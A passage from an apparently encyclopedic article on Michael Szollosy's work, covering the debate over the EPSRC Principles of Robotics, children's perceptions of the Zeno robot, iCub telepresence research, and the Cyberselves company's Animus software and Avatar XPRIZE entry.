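- Robots have significant psychological capacities, such as the ability to suffer, and people fail to notice.
- Robots have such capacities and people recognise them, so the two must find ways to live together.

Prescott calls robots "liminal", neither living like organisms nor simply mechanical, and cites Szollosy on why they attract wider fears about technology. (Prescott also discloses being a director of a company that develops companion robots, the kind of product rule 4 is most likely to affect.)

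Bryson had already considered the objection that companion robots need to deceive people in order to comfort them. Bryson says this is a question for experiments, but doubts it, since people become attached to fictional characters without believing they are real. Bryson answers those who think robots could be more than machines by saying that AI is an artefact by definition. That is true, but it doesn't settle what an artefact might think or feel. Bryson's better argument is ethical: people will own robots, and owning persons is wrong, so nobody should build a robot that is a person. This doesn't resolve Prescott's worry that someone might accidentally build a robot that can suffer.

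Coeckelbergh (2021) later looked for a position between "naïve instrumentalism" and "uncritical posthumanism" in *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*. Szollosy could accept much of this, since rejecting a fixed idea of the human doesn't require treating robots as persons.

### The workshop and the special issue

All of these commentaries except Coeckelbergh's come from a debate that began on 4 April 2016 at a workshop in Sheffield, which Prescott chaired at the annual convention of the AISB, a British society for AI research. According to *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017), the organisers asked whether the Principles were correct about robots and people, covered enough, and were usable. They received fourteen submissions. Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), for instance, found in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* that the five rules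 overlapped, and questioned whether they were sufficient.

Prescott and Szollosy edited the papers as a two-part special issue of the journal *Connection Science*. The first part formally published the Principles for the first time, with commentaries on the nature of robots and humans, on law and on weapons. The second part dealt with particular rules and included a two-page editorial by Prescott and Szollosy. It closed with Szollosy's *Rapporteur's report* (2017), which summarised the workshop's papers, presentations and discussion.

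According to the first editorial's summary of that report, participants voted on fourteen amendments, additions or reflections and adopted nine. Six won at least 67 per cent of the vote, one won 53 per cent, and several others got between 33 and 47 per cent. These figures account for only seven of the nine adopted. Participants argued heatedly over whether robots could ever be more than machines or tools. They agreed unanimously that the Principles should be amended "through a thorough and inclusive process". This was easier to agree on than the amendments because people with opposite views of robots could both support it.

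The text that Connection Science printed has only minor editorial corrections. Other organisations have since written their own lists. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes one from the engineering body IEEE, with eight general principles and more than 150 issues and recommendations. The British rules have had some influence, however. The British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its guide to the ethical design of robots. In a note of 2023, Bryson calls five principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, essentially the same five with improvements, and recommends those instead. (As an author of the earlier set, Bryson has some reason to see a resemblance.)

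So Szollosy was partly right that the Principles didn't endure. But the later lists relied on humanism more openly than the Principles had. The IEEE made human well-being its central concern and "Universal Human Values" one of its three pillars, and Bryson counts an explicit commitment to human well-being among the OECD's changes. It therefore seems less likely that humanism was the reason the Principles didn't last.

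### Lessons from GM food and Brexit

Prescott and Szollosy write in the first editorial that agreement among researchers is no longer enough, "if it ever was", because the public has its own ideas about robots and distrusts experts. Szollosy had already advised roboticists on talking to the public in *Lessons from Brexit and learning to better communicate robotics research and innovation*, published on Robohub on 27 July 2016, about a month after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The article grew out of a conference session in Sheffield led by Hilary Sutcliffe, director of MATTER, an organisation that was working with the university on responsible research and innovation. This practice involves the public and other affected groups while a technology is still being developed. By 2017 Szollosy was Sheffield Robotics' lead for public engagement and responsible research.

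Szollosy credits several of the main ideas to Sutcliffe:

- Protests are "proxies for other issues", so a vote about the EU may really express a feeling of having lost control.
- People have stopped listening to experts.
- Both attitudes involve nostalgia for simpler times.
- Researchers should watch the balance between optimism and hype in what they promise, a point Sutcliffe takes from Richard Jones.

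Szollosy adds the history and most of the argument about robots. Szollosy argues that global capitalism has taken control away from people but has no face, so politicians and newspapers supply one. In the referendum, that face was the immigrant's. The robot can serve the same purpose, as a mysterious stranger who takes jobs, and newspapers illustrate it with the Terminator. Szollosy also traces distrust of scientists through two centuries of *Frankenstein* stories, and responds to nostalgia for simpler times by saying they never existed, since markets and industrial powers always ruled people's lives.

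Szollosy draws lessons from how the debate over GM crops went, without judging whether the crops are good or bad. The label "Frankenstein foods" stuck, audiences doubted scientists' reassurances, and public fear drove decisions. Researchers who wait for a clearly defined problem before they talk to the public have probably waited too long. Szollosy concludes from the referendum that anxiety is real even when its grounds are false, and that correcting the facts while dismissing the feeling won't work. Exaggeration also creates distrust, as the Remain campaign found when its opponents called its warnings "Project Fear". Szollosy recommends a good soundbite, a strong story, careful promises, plain language and a wider range of people in science.

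Much of this is sensible, but Szollosy ignores some of it in the same article. Szollosy warns against big promises, then says researchers should reassure people that automation will bring more jobs elsewhere, or perhaps more leisure, which is itself a very big promise. Szollosy also asserts, without survey evidence, that robots cause more anxiety than climate change does.

A deeper problem is that the soundbites conflict with responsible innovation. Szollosy says the Sheffield programme is meant to go beyond "putting plasters over public concerns" and include those concerns in every decision. That gives the public a chance to change what researchers build, or to stop it, whereas soundbites are for winning people over to something researchers have already decided to build. Szollosy recommends both, and doesn't say what roboticists should do if they consult the public early and honestly and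 the public still says no.

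## Work with roboticists: children's views of robots, telepresence and Cyberselves

Szollosy's writings on fear are mostly about imaginary robots, but Szollosy also worked with colleagues at Sheffield who put people in front of real ones. In some of this research, the researchers asked children what they thought a small humanoid robot was. The rest let people see, hear and sometimes feel through a robot, and led to Cyberselves, a company Szollosy co-founded.

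### Is Zeno a person or a machine?

Zeno is a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall, with a face that can look happy or sad. David Cameron, a psychologist at Sheffield, led several studies of how children saw it, as part of an EU-funded project to develop a robot tutor. dblp lists Szollosy as a co-author of four of the resulting papers, from 2016 and 2017. Cameron is first author on all four, and Szollosy is between fourth and seventh. The two papers from 2017 don't list individual contributions.

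Cameron, Fernando and colleagues (2017), in *You made him be alive*, tested whether children find a robot more alive when it seems to move by itself. They recruited 72 children at two university events for the public and assigned them at random to three groups. One group saw Zeno standing still. Another watched a researcher press a button on Zeno's chest to make it pull faces. The last group saw the same faces but not the researcher who was secretly triggering them from a laptop. Each child then rated Zeno on a single scale, where positive scores meant more like a person, negative scores more like a machine, and zero an even mix. The average ratings were:

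| Age | Motionless | Researcher presses button | Seems to move by itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six and under | 0.88 | −0.70 | 0.24 |
| Over six | −0.67 | −0.43 | −0.17 |

Overall, the younger children rated Zeno as more like a person than the older ones did. The younger children also rated it as much more like a machine if they had seen someone operate it. The older children's ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups.

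The younger children gave the motionless robot the highest score. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that young children take movement as a sign of life, which would predict the opposite. Cameron and colleagues prefer Susan Carey's theory, in which young children also use faces and the little biology they know. They suggest that the moving Zeno may have seemed less alive because it made facial expressions for no reason, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

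The 72 children were split by age and group, so each average in the table is based on about twelve children. The paper reports that the sample gave a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small difference between the three groups, but the standard calculation gives roughly 40 per cent. The older children may therefore have cared about who was operating Zeno even though the study did not detect it.

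In an earlier study, children had tended to place Zeno between person and machine on a scale, but a scale with a midpoint invites people to choose it. To avoid this problem, Cameron, Fernando and colleagues (2017), in *Children's age influences their use of biological and mechanical questions*, collected 398 questions, including duplicates, that 91 primary school pupils wanted to ask Zeno after an activity with it. Children aged five to seven were more likely to ask about its bodily functions, such as what it ate, and about its age or birthday. Those aged nine and ten were more likely to ask what it could do, whether it had feelings and whether it was a boy. The researchers think the last question was a way of finding out how to treat it. Some children mixed the biological and mechanical categories, as in "Do you go to the doctors to get your wires checked?", but there were too few of these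 questions for statistical analysis.

The two age groups differed in more than age. The younger children all came from one school, played Simon Says with Zeno alone and spoke their questions into a microphone. The older ones came from another school, exercised with Zeno in front of their classmates and wrote their questions down while they waited. Any of this could explain part of the difference. The researchers also acknowledge that inviting children to question a robot suggests to them that it is something that can answer.

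Younger children probably see a humanoid robot as more of a person, but the evidence that children think of it as a hybrid is weaker.

Neither study included questions about fear or projection, so they don't test Szollosy's argument about monsters. A robot that is both person and machine recalls Winnicott's toy, which is both invented and real, but *You made him be alive* doesn't cite Winnicott.

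### The self in another body

Prescott led the research project *Cyberselves in Immersive Technologies* from November 2014 to November 2015. It studied how spending time in a virtual world or acting through another body affects people's sense of self. According to the project's award page, "cyberselves" are the people we become in virtual worlds, and they "could become as important to us as our 'real' selves".

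Szollosy was one of eight co-investigators. The others included the literary scholars Fabienne Collignon and Adam Piette, the philosophers Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu, the psychologist Tom Stafford, and the brain and robotics researcher Paul Verschure, then at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Some of the work was historical, since people imagined leaving their bodies through trance and drugs long before *The Matrix*. The team also planned experiments to compare immersion in virtual reality with immersion in the real world through a humanoid robot, and to find out how each changes people's ideas of their own bodies.

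The question of whether people can come to feel that a robot's body is their own suited Szollosy's critique of humanism, because anyone who can is not very self-contained. But none of the papers that dblp lists for Szollosy reports an experiment on this, and the telepresence papers are about the equipment.

In December 2017, Stafford (2017) announced that the project was restarting, with money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council for workshops and a touring roadshow. Visitors would be able to experience the world from the body of a humanoid robot, meet other social robots, try coding and virtual reality, and talk to researchers.

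The team also gave out questionnaires to see how the events changed people's perceptions of robots, according to Daniel Camilleri, an engineer who later co-founded the company. Mizzi, in *Cyberselves 2077*, an article in the University of Malta's magazine THINK, reports this but gives no results. They would have been useful. If people mainly fear imaginary robots, as Szollosy argues, meeting a real one should make them less afraid. (Even a good result would have needed some caution, since people who choose to visit a robot roadshow probably like robots more than most.)

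### Seeing and touching through iCub

Telepresence means seeing, hearing and acting in a distant place through a remotely operated robot. In *Towards a wearable interface for immersive telepresence in robotics* (2017), Martinez-Hernandez, Szollosy and colleagues describe a system they presented at a conference in May 2016. The system used iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a four-year-old child, which stayed in the Sheffield laboratory. The operator wore a virtual reality headset, headphones with a microphone, and gloves.

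When the operator turned their head, sensors in the headset measured the movement. The system sent the measurements over the internet to software that moved the robot's neck and eyes to match. A camera in each of iCub's eyes supplied the picture for the operator's corresponding eye, which gave a sense of depth. The system at first sent uncompressed images at only about four frames a second, and compressing them raised the rate to about 25.

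Sensors in the robot's palms and fingertips measured pressure on a scale from 0 to 255. The system converted the reading to between 0 and 3 volts, which drove small motors in the matching parts of the gloves, so a harder press made a stronger vibration. Microphones on either side of iCub picked up sound in stereo, and the operator could talk to people near the robot.

However, the operator couldn't move the robot's arms. They could feel someone touch iCub's hand but couldn't reach out to touch anything themselves, and the team left arm tracking for future work. The paper says that operators could perceive the texture and shape of objects, which seems optimistic given that the feedback came from a few vibrating motors. It also calls the delays imperceptible, but reports no measurements of them and no formal user study. The team did try the system from homes and public venues in Sheffield,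 from Oxford and from London, which shows that the connection worked outside the laboratory. A follow-up without Szollosy, *Multisensory wearable interface for immersion and telepresence in robotics* (2017), reports that people found the interface comfortable and had a vivid feeling of being somewhere else.

### Animus and Teleport

Robots have different bodies and sensors, so a system built for one, such as iCub, won't run on another without a lot of new programming. *Teleport* (Camilleri, Szollosy and Prescott, 2020) addresses this problem in one page. It was written for a conference in Cambridge that the organisers cancelled.

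The team's answer was Animus, software that sits between an application and a robot so that developers can write a program once and run it on many robots. It grew out of Camilleri's doctoral research at Sheffield. Camilleri compares it to Android, which lets the same app run on a Samsung or a Huawei phone. Animus can also support programs that control a robot partly or entirely without a human operator, which explains the paper's subtitle, "variable autonomy across platforms".

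Teleport was the first application built on Animus, and it does for many robots what the 2016 system did for iCub. According to PAL Robotics, which makes the wheeled robot TIAGo, the user logs in through a headset with handheld controllers, or through a computer or phone, and chooses a robot. Teleport sends the user's commands through the cloud and returns video and sound from the robot. With suitable equipment, the user can also operate the robot's hands and get some sense of an object's weight or texture.

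The phone comparison is limited because phones are all much alike, whereas robots may lack arms, legs or a sense of touch, which software cannot supply. In June 2021, the University of Sheffield invited people to "transport themselves into the body" of MiRo, the animal-like robot, and race it through a maze. Participants steered with a keyboard and watched in a web browser. This made telepresence easy to try, but it was much closer to driving a remote-controlled car with a camera than to having another body.

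### The company

Cyberselves became a company on 13 March 2020, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cyberselves, a new Sheffield Robotics spin-out company*. Szollosy co-founded it and was its chief operating officer. Camilleri led the technical side. Robotics and Innovation's *Cyberselves competing for US$8m robotic avatar prize* calls him chief technology officer, while Mizzi calls him chief executive.

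The company sold software and didn't make robots. One early customer was the UK Ministry of Defence. Halldale's *Partnering to Remove Humans from Dangerous Situations* describes a contract that Cyberselves won with VRAI, a virtual reality company in Gateshead. Their project, TEL-E3, combined Animus with VRAI's software for recording how users perform and a suit that lets the wearer feel touch. The planned demonstration used the KUKA youBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm. Possible uses included bomb disposal and nuclear decommissioning. A second project, TEL-SUBSEA, dealt with underwater robots. The ministry's programme shared £800,000 among eleven projects, an average of about £73,000 each, so these were small contracts.

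The research project was meant to find out what acting through a robot does to a person, but by then the aim had changed. A bomb disposal team needs the operator to be safe and the robot to be easy to control, and changes in anyone's idea of the self matter much less.

### The Avatar XPRIZE

The company's biggest public test was the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a $10 million competition to build a robot through which a person can see, hear and act somewhere else. The judges operated the robots themselves after a short training session, which made the test much harder than a demonstration by the developers.

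In the semi-finals in Miami in September 2021, the robots had to complete a child's jigsaw, raise a glass in a toast and feel the texture of a vase. XPRIZE, the foundation that ran the competition, ranked Cyberselves seventh of the 15 teams that qualified for the final. After judges had visited teams that couldn't travel, Cyberselves was tenth, with 90.75 points out of 100 (Behnke 2024). The 15 teams that qualified in Miami shared $2 million, about $133,000 each.

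For the final, Cyberselves merged with Touchlab, an Edinburgh company that makes electronic skin for robots, and entered a modified TIAGo. Touch was a sensible focus, because the semi-final judges had given only 54 per cent of the available points for feeling forces and textures remotely. The final took place in Long Beach, California, in November 2022. Behnke, Adams and Locke (2023), in *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*, describe its ten tasks, which included picking out a heavy canister, using a power drill and finding a rough stone by touch. The robots had to run on batteries and communicate over Wi-Fi.

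Seventeen teams competed on the first day, and the best twelve went on to the second. Cyberselves and Touchlab were not among them. XPRIZE (2022) announced that the winner was NimbRo, Behnke's team from the University of Bonn, which finished all ten tasks in under six minutes. The University of Sheffield's *Spin-out Cyberselves pushes technology to exciting new spaces in global competition* says that the British team didn't win, but not that it went out on the first day.

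The three prizewinners had built or adapted their own robots and designed the controls for them. This suggests that a system made for one particular robot may outperform software meant to work on any robot. But the competition gave no points for running the same program on a different robot, so it didn't test the main advantage of Animus.

The final also produced some evidence on the project's original question. Behnke and colleagues report that the judges who operated the robot soon used it as if it were their own body, but that the feeling broke when they had to talk to team members in the room with them. Szollosy said in a 2022 interview with Industry Europe that after more than an hour in a robot "you forget about your own body", which may also be true, but the judges' experience suggests that people are easily reminded of it.

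### What became of the forecasts

In the same interview, the founders said they had cut the delay to 150 milliseconds, less than half that of an ordinary video call, and Camilleri thought 80 to 85 per cent of people would be comfortable using the system. The interview includes no test results for either figure. The founders also claimed a record distance of about 7,000 kilometres, from Sheffield to Doha, although the cities are about 5,300 kilometres apart in a straight line.

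Szollosy predicted that Animus would be "the Android and Windows to spark a revolution in robotics". There is no sign that this has happened. Camilleri had explained to Mizzi why it would be hard. Robots have few users because they have few apps, and few developers write apps because there are few users. Animus was supposed to break this cycle but faced the same problem, since developers have little reason to learn a universal language until many robots use it. The founders also found that British investors were cautious and used to thinking of a robot as hardware and software together.

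Before the XPRIZE final, Camilleri also told Mizzi that telepresence would become "a mainstream way of travelling" within five years. Most of that time has passed, and telepresence has not become mainstream. The pandemic had made the idea attractive, and in 2021 Szollosy suggested that robots could keep parts of the tourism industry going under travel restrictions. Tourists went back to travelling in person when the restrictions ended.

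It is unclear whether Cyberselves still trades. After the final, Szollosy said the company was looking forward to developing the technology further. The last dated news of its work is from that competition in November 2022, though a small software company can carry on for years without publicity.
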